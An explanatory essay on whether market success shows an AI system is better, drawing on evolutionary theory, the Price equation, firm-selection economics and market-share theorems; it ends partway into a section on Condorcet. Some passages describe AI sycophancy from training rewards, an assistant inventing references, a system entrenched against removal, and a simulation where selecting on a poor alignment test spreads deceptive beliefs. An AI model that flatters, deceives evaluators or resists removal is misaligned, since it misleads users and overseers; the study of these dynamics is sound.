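# Does Success in Competition Show That an AI System Is Better?

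## How AI systems compete and what it would mean for one to be better

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, compete for users, paying customers, and the money and computing power for further development. Some reach millions of people. Others lose their users, or their developers withdraw them. Competitive selection is the process by which some systems gain users, copies or successors at the expense of others. Like brands of soap, AI systems can compete without trying to win, because people and firms choose one over another.

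An AI system's fitness is its rate of spread relative to its rivals. Its merit is how good it is by a standard that can be stated without mentioning its spread, such as accuracy, safety or benefit to users. Many people infer merit from fitness when they assume that an assistant used by most of the public is probably the better one. This inference is sometimes sound. For example, programmers who use an assistant to repair their code soon find out whether the code runs. But an assistant can also spread because it comes preinstalled on phones.

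### What competes, and who chooses

A model is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers make versions of a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower data), quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines) or fitting it with an adapter (a small add-on that changes its behaviour). A product combines one or more models with an interface, a price and a name. One model can be used in dozens of products, and a company can replace the model in a product overnight while keeping the name and the customers. The number of people who use a product is therefore weak evidence about any particular model.

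Few public records show which earlier models closed commercial systems descend from. More information is available on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and alter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which models descend from which among 1.86 million on the site. One family starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies were made directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had further models made from them.

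A selector is whoever or whatever decides which system continues. It can be a person choosing an app or a hospital buying an assistant for four thousand staff who had no say. Developers select first, when they decide which of several trained candidates to release and which to build on next. Leaderboards select by directing attention to some systems, and regulators by forbidding sales. Software can also be a selector, such as a program that sends each request to whichever model can answer it at the lowest price.

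Spread can also be measured in several ways, by users, requests, money, copies or successor models. Adoption share is the fraction of users, requests or spending that goes to one system. A system can lead on one measure and trail on another, so which model is fittest depends on the measure used. Among the Hugging Face models that Laufer and colleagues catalogued, a detector of sexually explicit images had the most downloads, but FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most models derived directly from it.

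### Lewontin's three conditions

The comparison between machines and species is nearly as old as Darwin's theory; the novelist Samuel Butler drew it in 1863. A precise version needs a statement of what natural selection requires, and the one that most writers on AI use comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

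1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Fitness is heritable: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed how little this assumes. Inheritance can be cultural or genetic, and it doesn't matter why some kinds do better than others. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria can grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. A growing market works the same way. If one assistant goes from 10 million users to 40 million while another goes from 10 million to 20 million, the second drops from half of the pair's users to a third without losing any users.

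AI systems clearly vary and spread at different rates, but heritability is harder to establish. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses a looser condition, that later systems resemble earlier ones. He argues that developers satisfy it even when they train a model from scratch, because they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. The Hugging Face records partly support this. Models of one family resemble each other more than random pairs do; about 85 per cent of offspring kept their parent's licence, and 77 per cent kept its task. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. This suggests that the people who modify models tend to change them in similar ways, for instance from many languages towards English alone. These findings rest on the descriptions that uploaders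 attach to their models, not on how the models behave, and tools that fill in those descriptions automatically may account for some of the resemblance.

Lewontin's own wording instead requires that success run in families. AI products can meet this condition without any quality being passed from one version to the next. A new version of a popular assistant takes over the old one's name, place on the home screen and subscribers, so it would start with a large market share even if it were worse.

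In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition often meets Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Engineers borrow good ideas from rival lines as well as their own, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do before they make it. Whether such a process counts as natural selection is disputed, but whenever systems vary and some spread faster than others, we can still ask whether the ones that spread faster are better.

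### Is "the fittest spread" an empty claim?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a long-standing objection to "survival of the fittest". If biologists define fitness as the rate of reproduction, the principle means only that organisms with higher rates of reproduction leave more offspring, and no observation could count against it. Explanations of success in AI can easily become circular in the same way. Suppose a commentator says that an assistant took over the market because it was the fittest and, when asked how we know, points to its market share. The commentator is then explaining the market share with a claim whose only evidence is that same market share, and has offered no evidence about the assistant's quality.

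In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied by defining fitness as a propensity, or disposition, to leave a certain number of offspring, whether or not the organism actually leaves them. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith illustrates this with a coin in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. A fair coin has a propensity to land heads about half the time, even if it lands tails on every toss. The usual measure of an organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring. An organism with a half chance of leaving none and a half chance of leaving ten has an expected number of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

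Suppose two companies launch assistants that are identical except in name. A celebrity praises one of them, and it ends the year with ten times as many users. If fitness means actual spread, that assistant was ten times fitter, but on the propensity definition the two were equally fit and one was lucky. The propensity definition avoids circularity because the claim that the fitter system will probably spread further can now turn out to be false. Researchers could test it by offering both assistants to randomly chosen people on the same terms and seeing which they keep before looking at the market.

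Godfrey-Smith has doubts about propensities. An organism has an actual number of offspring, but it is not obvious that it also has an "expected" number that is a real feature of the world and not just a measure of our ignorance. Biologists call the actual number realized fitness, and this is the kind of fitness that market figures measure for AI systems. A biologist who shares Godfrey-Smith's doubts can use "fitness" to mean only realized fitness and still believe in natural selection.

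Another objection applies more directly to AI. Sober points out in *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is* that two traits which always occur together must have the same fitness, even if one promotes survival and the other does nothing or does harm. Suppose every copy of an assistant writes good code and also invents references. Both traits spread at the same rate. The trial with randomly chosen people would show that they keep the assistant, but not which trait made them keep it.

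So the propensity reply fixes the logical problem, but it does not show that fitter systems are better, because a system can be disposed to spread for almost any reason. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in daily operations that its owners hesitate to remove it. The second is more likely to persist, but that is no reason to think it is better at anything.

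Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by the biologist Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA copied by an enzyme. With a substance that hindered copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the substance was present. Similarly, an AI assistant may win when buyers compare prices but lose when they compare error rates.

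### Four meanings of "better"

One AI system can be better than another by at least four standards. It may do its task better. It may be more satisfying to the person or organisation that chooses it. It may do that chooser more good, which is different from satisfying them. Or it may do more good to everyone it affects, including people who never chose it.

Two imaginary assistants, Alder and Birch, help a shopkeeper who sells garden tools by post write letters to past customers. Alder completely rewrites the shopkeeper's drafts, and its letters bring in sales, partly because they announce a made-up closing date for the sale. Birch praises the drafts and changes a few words.

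| Standard | Alder | Birch | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task: orders per thousand letters | 30 | 22 | Alder |
| Satisfies the chooser: shopkeeper's rating out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | Birch |
| Benefits the chooser: added profit per month | €900 | €500 | Alder |
| Benefits everyone affected: added profit minus customers' losses on tools they did not want | €900 − €700 = €200 | €500 − €0 = €500 | Birch |

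If shopkeepers choose an assistant by how pleasant it is to work with, Birch will spread. This will be good evidence that Birch satisfies them, but misleading evidence about the quality of its letters and its effect on their profits. Birch is also better overall for the people affected, but only by coincidence, since no shopkeeper asked the customers. If shopkeepers go by their accounts instead, Alder will spread, which is better for the shop but worse overall. In the table, the assistant that does the task better also benefits the shopkeeper more, but this isn't always the case. If Alder cost €500 a month more than Birch, it would still write the letters that sell, but the shop would do better with Birch.

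Only the last row depends on the judgment that a euro lost by a customer counts as much as a euro gained by the shop. Someone who thinks it was wrong to invent the closing date, however much money that made, would reject Alder without doing the calculation.

Hendrycks makes a related distinction between being useful to users and only appearing useful, either of which makes a product more likely to spread. This difference can arise during training, when developers reward a model for answers that people judge to be right, including answers that match those people's mistakes. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

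### A system's own features and its circumstances

Even if the standard is chosen carefully, the system may have had little to do with its own success. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and rates populations on several scales. One of them, S, measures how much differences in reproductive success depend on the intrinsic features of the individuals. An intrinsic feature is one that a thing has regardless of what else exists or how those other things are arranged. Chemical composition is an intrinsic feature, unlike being in a certain place or being somebody's cousin.

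In a set of reviews of the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss what follows when S is low. Dennett writes that selection is then "as good as random". For example, egg and sperm cells in the human body can found a new generation and liver cells cannot, because of their location rather than any intrinsic property.

A model that a phone maker installs on every handset is in much the same position as the egg cell, except that a firm can buy a good location and hold it for years. This makes it even harder to infer merit from market share. A low S in a market therefore need not mean that the outcome is random, since success may closely track something else, such as the owner's wealth or an early start. Unlike luck, such lasting advantages don't tend to average out over many launches.

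Such an advantage can still run out. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft protected by requiring it for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. Users encountered errors and broken pages, the browser became known as slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft retired it in 2022.

A rough test is to imagine two systems swapping circumstances, such as price, default placement, brand and launch date. S is high if the more successful system would still come out ahead after the swap, and low if the other system would overtake it. Some features can't be assigned cleanly to either the system or its circumstances. How well an assistant works with a firm's other software, for example, depends on both. A high S also doesn't show that a system has more merit, since Birch's flattery is as intrinsic to it as skill with letters is to Alder, but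 flattery isn't a merit.

### What the inference needs

How much someone must show to argue from popularity that an AI system is better depends on what "better" means. The claim that a popular assistant satisfies the people who choose it needs only the early links below, while the claim that it is better for everyone needs all of them. If a needed link fails, the popular system may still be better, but its popularity is no longer a good reason to think so.

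- Across the systems on offer, those with more merit spread faster, and their successors keep that merit.
- Choosers find out something about merit for themselves and do not merely copy one another.
- The system owes its success to its own features more than to a head start, a default setting or the cost of switching.
- What satisfies choosers also benefits them.
- The tests that developers and leaderboards use to narrow the field favour merit, and not just high scores.
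- Buyers can detect the faults that matter before they commit themselves.
- Harms to people who had no part in the choice are small, or someone makes the choosers take them into account.

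## What selection changes: growth and quality in the Price equation

Popularity is evidence of merit only if better AI systems tend to spread faster than worse ones. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that George Price derived around 1970, shows how much this tendency, or the opposite one, changes the average quality of the systems people use. It divides any change in a population's average into a part that comes from some members spreading faster than others and a part that comes from changes in the members themselves. Biologists use it for organisms, but *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language and notes that it holds for any mode of transmission, including learning and culture.

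### The equation, step by step

Suppose several AI assistants each start the year with a share *s* of all users. An assistant's growth factor *g* is its number of users at the end of the year divided by its number at the start, so 1.2 means 20 per cent growth. Its quality *q* is its score on the standard of merit we choose, such as the percentage of medical questions it answers correctly. *G* and *Q* are the averages of *g* and *q* across all the assistants, weighted by *s*.

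An assistant that grows as fast as the average keeps its share, and one that grows twice as fast doubles it. In general, an assistant's share at the end of the year is *s* × *g*/*G*, where *g*/*G* is its fitness.

Suppose that no developer changes anything during the year. Average quality can then change only because the shares do. If we recalculate the average with the new shares and subtract the old average, we get:

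Change due to selection = (average of *g* × *q* − *G* × *Q*)/*G* = Cov(*g*, *q*)/*G*

Cov(*g*, *q*) is the covariance of growth and quality. It is positive if assistants of above-average quality tend to grow faster than average, negative if they tend to grow more slowly, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

In practice developers do change their assistants, and the quality of each one moves by some amount Δ*q*. An upgrade reaches only the people who use the assistant at the end of the year, so it counts in proportion to the new share. Adding these changes gives the whole equation:

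Δ*Q* = Cov(*g*, *q*)/*G* + (average of *g* × Δ*q*)/*G*

The term with the covariance is the selection term. The rest is the within-system term, which biologists call transmission because for them it records how offspring differ from their parents. *Price's equation made clear* points out that selection is defined as the change that comes from shifts in how common things are, while transmission is a label for everything else. For AI assistants, that includes retraining, bug fixes and better search tools, as well as any loss of quality when a developer moves users to a cheaper version.

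### An average that rises while selection lowers it

Three imaginary assistants, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, divide a market between them. Elm is the best and Cedar the worst, but Cedar grows fastest.

| Assistant | Share at start | Quality | Growth factor | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 0.5 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Dogwood | 0.3 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Elm | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Average quality at the start is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 67. Average growth is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the market stays the same size. The average of growth times quality is 36 + 21 + 8 = 65. The selection term is therefore (65 − 1.0 × 67)/1.0 = −2, and average quality falls from 67 to 65 even though no assistant has become worse.

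*Causal attribution by the chain rule* writes the equation in a form that shows this more clearly. The selection term is the sum of each assistant's change in share multiplied by its old quality. Cedar gains a tenth of the market and Elm loses a tenth, so the term is 0.1 × 60 − 0.1 × 80 = −2. A tenth of the market has in effect switched from an assistant that scores 80 to one that scores 60.

Suppose all three developers also improve their assistants by 3 points during the year. The scores become 63, 73 and 83, and the average at the end is 37.8 + 21.9 + 8.3 = 68. Average quality has risen by 1, the sum of −2 from selection and +3 from the upgrades. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that competition was rewarding the better assistants, when users were moving to the worst one.

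So the improvement in AI assistants over the past few years does not show that selection among them favoured quality. Selection could have worked against quality throughout while better training more than made up for it. Competition may still have caused some of the improvement, since developers who fear losing customers have a reason to improve their products. But that effect appears in the within-system term, and it gives no reason to think that the assistant with the most users is the best one available.

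### Where to draw the line between selection and upgrades

The answer also depends on what we count as one system. When a company replaces the model inside a product, an analyst who tracks products will record a change within one system, while an analyst who tracks models will record that one model lost all its users and a new one appeared. Both can use the same data correctly and still disagree about how much selection there was.

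A related choice arises when some systems improve more than others. Suppose that only Elm is upgraded, from 80 to 90, in the year it loses half its users. Average quality then falls from 67 to 66. In the standard version of the equation, selection still contributes −2, and the upgrade contributes only 1 point because Elm ends the year with a tenth of the market. Another version, which the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers, weights the upgrade by Elm's share at the start of the year, so the upgrade contributes 2 points. Selection then contributes −3, because users were leaving an assistant that was both good and improving.

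*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes advantages and drawbacks of both versions. It gives the example of very sick animals that would pass on a greatly altered trait if they had offspring, but never have any. These animals add nothing to transmission in the standard version, because they transmit nothing, but Okasha's version still counts the change they would have passed on. Likewise, a major improvement to an assistant that everybody has abandoned counts only in Okasha's version. The standard version is more useful for working out what people ended up using, and Okasha's for comparing how fast developers improve their systems.

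### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A positive selection term shows that growth and quality were positively correlated, but not that quality caused the growth. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, a distinction he restates in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait only when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

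His illustration is a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs. The discs have holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls fall all the way down and larger ones stop higher up. All the smallest balls happen to be black, so the bottom fills with black balls. The toy selects for small size. It also selects black balls, but not for being black, since a small green ball would have fallen just as far.

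Much the same can happen to accuracy in a market for AI. Suppose two assistants each have half the users, and people choose only by speed. The fast one answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and the slow one 70 per cent. If the fast assistant has a growth factor of 1.3 and the slow one 0.7, the average accuracy of the answers people get rises from 75 to 76.5 per cent. This is selection of accuracy but not selection for it, because users chose only by speed. If the fast assistant were instead accurate 60 per cent of the time and the slow one still 70, the same choices would lower average accuracy from 65 to 63.5 per cent.

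This matters when we generalize from one case to another. If users respond to accuracy itself, we can expect the next popular assistant to be accurate too. But if they respond to speed, and the fast assistants just happened to be accurate, popularity will stop being a sign of accuracy once someone builds a fast assistant that makes more mistakes.

Biologists know several ways a trait can spread by being linked to one that selection favors. One gene may have two effects, only one of them useful. In genetic hitchhiking, two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so selection for one also spreads the other, even if it is harmful. Traits of AI systems can easily be linked in both ways. One round of training can change several of a model's habits at once, and a company can sell a good model and a poor one in the same package.

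Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them selection favoured. They reasoned that natural selection has no mind with which to tell the traits apart, and that there are no general laws about which traits are favoured. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal matter. Every animal with a heart that pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise, but we could still ask how well animals would do if their hearts pumped silently, or thumped without pumping. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves accept that we can find out which ingredient of whisky on the rocks makes people drunk by serving the whisky without the ice and then the ice without the whisky. Geneticists do the equivalent when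 they disable one gene at a time in laboratory animals.

Sober seems right about this, and his method suits software particularly well. To learn why people keep one assistant and not another, a developer can slow down the accurate assistant for some randomly chosen users, or make the fast one less accurate for others, and see who leaves. The developer couldn't learn this from market shares alone, even with many years of data.

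### Selecting on a test score

Developers often can't observe the quality they care about, so they select on a proxy, a measurable signal such as a test score. The Price equation shows what to expect. If selection depends only on the score, true quality will improve only to the extent that it accompanies the score. Suppose that each extra point on a test goes with 0.3 points of true quality on average. Selection that raises the average score by 10 points will then raise true quality by about 3. If there is no relationship between the two, it will not raise true quality at all, however strict the selection is. (This assumes that the relationship is a straight line. If the highest scores come mainly from systems that are good at passing tests, the result will be worse.)

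Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this process on a computer. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", not a language model. Each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how good it makes the model look on a test of alignment (roughly, of whether the model behaves as people would want). It also has a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief that makes the model look good on the test but does harm counts as deceptive.

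Each test question draws on some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average alignment signal of those beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, and true value does not directly affect this. In particular, Eicher varied the correlation between signal and true value, which represents how good the test is, and the strength of selection, which is how much a higher score improves a model's chances of being copied. Eicher ran each setting 50 times from different random starting points.

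In the simplest version, final test scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation between signal and true value. The average true value at the end was −0.028 when the two were unrelated and 0.398 when they were perfectly correlated. A developer looking only at the scores could not have told these two outcomes apart.

The share of deceptive beliefs, those that look good but do harm, fell from about 35 per cent with an uncorrelated test to zero with a perfect one. With an uncorrelated test, a quarter of beliefs would be deceptive before any selection, since half look good and half of those do harm. Selection on that test therefore increased the share of deceptive beliefs, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and left beliefs that looked good, many of them harmful.

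Stronger selection did not make up for a poor test. Across all the selection strengths tested, the average true value at the end stayed between 0.174 and 0.227, and the share of deceptive beliefs between 19 and 21 per cent. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle on one collection of beliefs sooner, almost at once instead of after many generations. This version had no mutation, so selection could only spread collections that existed at the start, however strong it was.

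Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups: benign, fairly neutral, and deceptive, where the deceptive beliefs looked as good on the test as the benign ones. When the deceptive group supplied a tenth of the initial beliefs, about 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't show a threefold increase. Beliefs vary within each group, and the final figure also counts some from the neutral group that look good and do harm.

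Mutation replaces some of a model's beliefs with new ones at random, which gives selection new variation to act on. Under the strongest selection in this part of the study, average test scores reached 0.96 with mutation, compared with 0.70 without it. But true value with mutation was slightly lower under the strongest selection (−0.083) than under the weakest (−0.058). Eicher sees this as evidence of a general risk that new variation gives selection more ways to favour deceptive beliefs.

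Improving the correlation between signal and value over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points compared with the basic set-up, but it also lowered test scores. Adding new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when Eicher tried it alone. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, reducing the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raising true value without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

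The simulation is heavily simplified, so its numbers are not estimates for any real AI system. Beliefs are separate items that don't interact, every model has the same number of them, and in most versions their values never change. All the evaluators judge alike. Harm never affects a model's chances of being copied, whereas in reality a model that did something disastrous might be withdrawn. The reason for the result about correlation still applies outside the simulation, because it follows from the arithmetic of selection. It would hold for a hospital choosing software by its score on a sales demonstration as much as for a developer choosing models.

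### Do better firms grow faster?

Economists were debating the link between growth and quality long before AI companies existed. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that markets select firms much as nature selects organisms. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners' reasoning. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and we might call them wise even though they chose it by luck.

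Alchian claimed less for this process than later writers did. A firm needs only to make a profit, not the largest profit, and it can do that by being a little better than its competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Similarly, an AI assistant might lead the market because it was the best available when none was very good.

He also warned against treating long success as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and in each, one player will have been ahead the entire time. So before we can learn anything from a firm's hundred years in business, we need to know how many firms started out. The same applies to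 a popular AI model on a site that hosts well over a million models. The Price equation does not correct for luck, because it uses the growth that actually occurred, whatever caused it. When only three or four systems dominate a market, one lucky launch can decide whether the selection term is positive or negative.

Three years later Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. He held that we can treat surviving firms as if they did, because those that did not would have failed. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts this argument and reviews later attempts to prove it, which have had mixed results. From the 1960s on, Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson showed that the argument holds in a model where firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. The most profitable firms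 then grow the most and come to dominate.

But when profits are uncertain, the firm that earns its owners the most may not last the longest. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that owners who want the greatest expected value from a firm should withdraw money as dividends once its reserves reach a certain level. This limits the firm's reserves, so a run of bad years will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that holds on to more of its cash earns its owners less but lasts longer. Blume and Easley themselves found in 2002 that when prices respond to what firms do, the growth of one kind of firm can change which kind is most profitable. As a result, the market may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

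Even when markets select for profit, profit is not the same as doing the job well. Most studies of productivity measure a firm's output in money, because few records give prices and quantities separately. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where such records exist, which let them distinguish physical productivity, the amount of goods a producer makes from given resources, from revenue productivity, the money those goods bring in.

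If one factory makes 100 bricks per hour of work and sells them at €1 each, and another makes 80 and sells them at €1.30 because it is close to the building sites, the first is physically more productive, but the second takes in €104 per hour compared with €100. In the industries that Foster and colleagues studied, physically efficient producers tended to charge lower prices, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Survival depended on both efficiency and demand. Earlier studies that used revenue had mixed the two together and so underestimated the effect of each. In Sober's terms, markets select for profitability, and efficiency is one cause of profitability. Similarly, an AI company's revenue per user may be high because the assistant is good or because its customers have few alternatives.

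In *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016) tested whether selection favours quality in health care, where this might seem unlikely because patients know little about medicine and insurance pays most of the bill. They used records of heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, and hip and knee replacements from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They estimated each hospital's quality in several ways, adjusting for how ill its patients were, and compared it with the hospital's size and its growth over the following two years.

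Better hospitals were generally larger and grew faster. A hospital whose heart-attack survival rate was 1 percentage point higher than that of others in the same area had about 17 per cent more heart-attack patients in 2008, and that number grew by 1.5 percentage points more over the next two years. Hospitals with lower readmission rates usually had more patients too, as did those that followed medical guidelines more closely.

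Hospitals that scored higher on patient satisfaction, which covers such things as quiet rooms and communication with nurses, treated fewer patients for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Satisfaction was also slightly negatively correlated with survival. Whether the hospital market rewarded quality therefore depended on which kind of quality was measured. The market also did not penalize hospitals that used more resources to achieve the same results. Chandra and colleagues note that this outcome may look better to an insured patient than to someone who also considers the cost.

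Size could also lead to quality, because surgeons and nurses improve with practice. Chandra and colleagues had some evidence that choice played a part. The link between quality and patient numbers was stronger among patients transferred from another hospital, who usually have more say in where they go, than among those who arrived through the emergency room. The average heart-attack patient also behaved as though willing to travel 1.8 miles further for a survival rate 1 percentage point higher. Patients, or the doctors and relatives who chose for them, may have relied on something that tends to accompany good care, such as reputation, rather than on the survival rates themselves.

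Finally, the study broke down the improvement in survival from 1996 to 2008, using a close relative of the Price equation that also allows for hospitals opening or closing. For heart attacks, the 30-day survival rate rose by 3.9 percentage points. Improvement within hospitals, with each hospital's share of patients held at its original level, accounted for 77 per cent of this rise, and shifts of patients between hospitals accounted for the other 23 per cent. For heart failure and pneumonia, where survival rose less, the shifts accounted for 18 and 6 per cent of the gains.

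Of that 23 per cent of the total gain, 16 percentage points came from hospitals that improved and gained patients over the same period. The arrival of good hospitals added about 5 points and the departure of poor ones about 2, so patients moving to hospitals that were already better in 1996 contributed almost nothing. The standard Price equation would count the 16 points as change within hospitals, whereas Okasha's version would count them as selection.

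## When popularity is evidence of quality

We can use the Price equation only if we already know how good each system is. But most people choosing an AI assistant know roughly which one is popular and want to work out whether it is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much they can learn from its popularity.

Suppose that two assistants compete, that we have no idea which is better, and that we then learn that one of them leads the market. We need to know how likely this assistant was to lead if it is the better one, and how likely if it is the worse one. Dividing the chance for a better assistant by the chance for a worse one gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says:

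Odds that the leader is better = odds before we knew of the lead × likelihood ratio

If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.5. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability that the leader is better becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60.

Now suppose the leader is a strong incumbent that comes with most phones. It had a 0.9 chance of leading if it is better and a 0.8 chance if it is worse, so the probability that it is better is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. We learn very little from its lead, because we expected it to lead anyway. We would learn more if it lost. The chance of that was 0.1 if it is better and 0.2 if it is worse, so the probability that it is better would fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33.

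Other evidence matters too. If an accuracy test has left us thinking the leader has only a 20 per cent chance of being better, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises this to 27 per cent, so we should still choose its rival.

### A theorem about market share

Ban and Linial (2014), in *Market Share Indicates Quality*, looked for the weakest assumptions about customers under which a bigger market share points towards the better product. In their model, customers decide in each round whether to use each product. A product's quality is the chance that using it satisfies the customer. This chance never changes, it is the same for everyone, and nobody can observe it directly. Customers can follow almost any rule, and different customers can follow different rules, on four conditions:

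- A better record with a product never makes a customer less likely to use it again. For example, someone whose three uses went badly, well and well must be at least as likely to return as if they had gone badly, well and badly.
- A bigger market share never puts a customer off, though customers may ignore market share altogether.
- Customers treat the products alike except for their own experience and the market shares, so price and brand make no difference.
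- At the outset, neither product is more likely than the other to be better or to have the larger share.

Ban and Linial proved that the product with the larger share is then at least as likely to be the better one as the worse one.

The proof compares the same customer in two imaginary worlds. The product satisfies her 60 per cent of the time in the first and 80 per cent in the second. For each use, we draw one random number between 0 and 1 and apply it in both worlds. She is satisfied if the number is below the product's quality, which is 0.6 in the first world and 0.8 in the second. A draw of 0.5 satisfies her in both worlds, 0.7 only in the second, and 0.9 in neither. Her record with the better product is therefore never worse, because every use that satisfies her in the first world also satisfies her in the second.

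As long as she has used the product equally often in both worlds, she is at least as likely to use it again in the world where it is better. So we can link her decisions, as we did her satisfaction, so that whenever she uses the worse version she also uses the better one. If she has already used the better version more often, one round cannot put it behind, because a round adds at most one use. Total use of the better version therefore never falls below that of the worse one. The same holds for a whole market, and customers who follow the crowd can only add to the better version's advantage. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which product is probably better.

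The theorem gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Ban and Linial describe a market in which more than half the customers use only the current leader. Whichever product gets ahead stays ahead, so its share is no evidence of its quality. The theorem still holds, because "at least as likely" includes "equally likely", a likelihood ratio of 1.

If customers avoid popular products, the theorem can fail. Suppose every customer but one avoids whichever product is ahead, and the remaining customer returns only to products that satisfied her last time. She is more likely to return to only the better product than to only the worse one. When she returns to only the better product, it leads by one sale, so everyone else stops buying it in the next round and the worse product overtakes it.

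AI products don't meet several of the conditions. They differ in price and brand, and some come preinstalled. Ban and Linial suggest counting price as part of quality, so that market share indicates value for money. But an assistant can suit programmers and frustrate novelists, so no single quality figure applies to all its users. And because the model defines quality as the chance of satisfying a customer, the theorem could at best show that a popular assistant is satisfying.

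Changes in quality are a bigger difficulty. When quality varies from round to round, a better product may no longer be likely to gain more use. It is still likely to if quality never rises, but AI developers try to improve their products. An assistant that improves after its early users have given up on it may be the best available and still have few users.

Firms can also deliberately weaken this evidence. In *Why Do Market Shares Matter?*, Caminal and Vives modelled two firms whose customers take a high market share as a sign of quality. The firms compete for market share beyond what short-run profit would justify, to influence what customers believe. An AI company that gives its assistant away could have the same motive. If a worse assistant can gain a lead this way almost as easily as a better one can through quality, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the lead is only weak evidence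 of quality.

Still, market share can follow quality closely. *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) studied 19 markets for personal-computer products, such as word processors, spreadsheets and web browsers, in the 1980s and 1990s. Two trained raters turned reviews from computer magazines into quality scores. In 34 cases a brand overtook a larger rival in market share, and in 30 of these it had recently overtaken the rival in quality or was already better. Excel, for example, passed its rival Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. Quality scores helped predict later market shares, but not the other way round, so reviewers were probably not just praising whatever sold well.

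However, the buyers could read the same magazines and may have followed the reviews. If they did, someone who had already read the reviews would have learned little more from the sales figures. Tellis and colleagues also argue that buyers who copy others can help the better brand win, as long as some of the people they copy have judged quality for themselves.

### Many independent judgments

How strongly a large number of users indicates quality depends on how many of them made up their own minds. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

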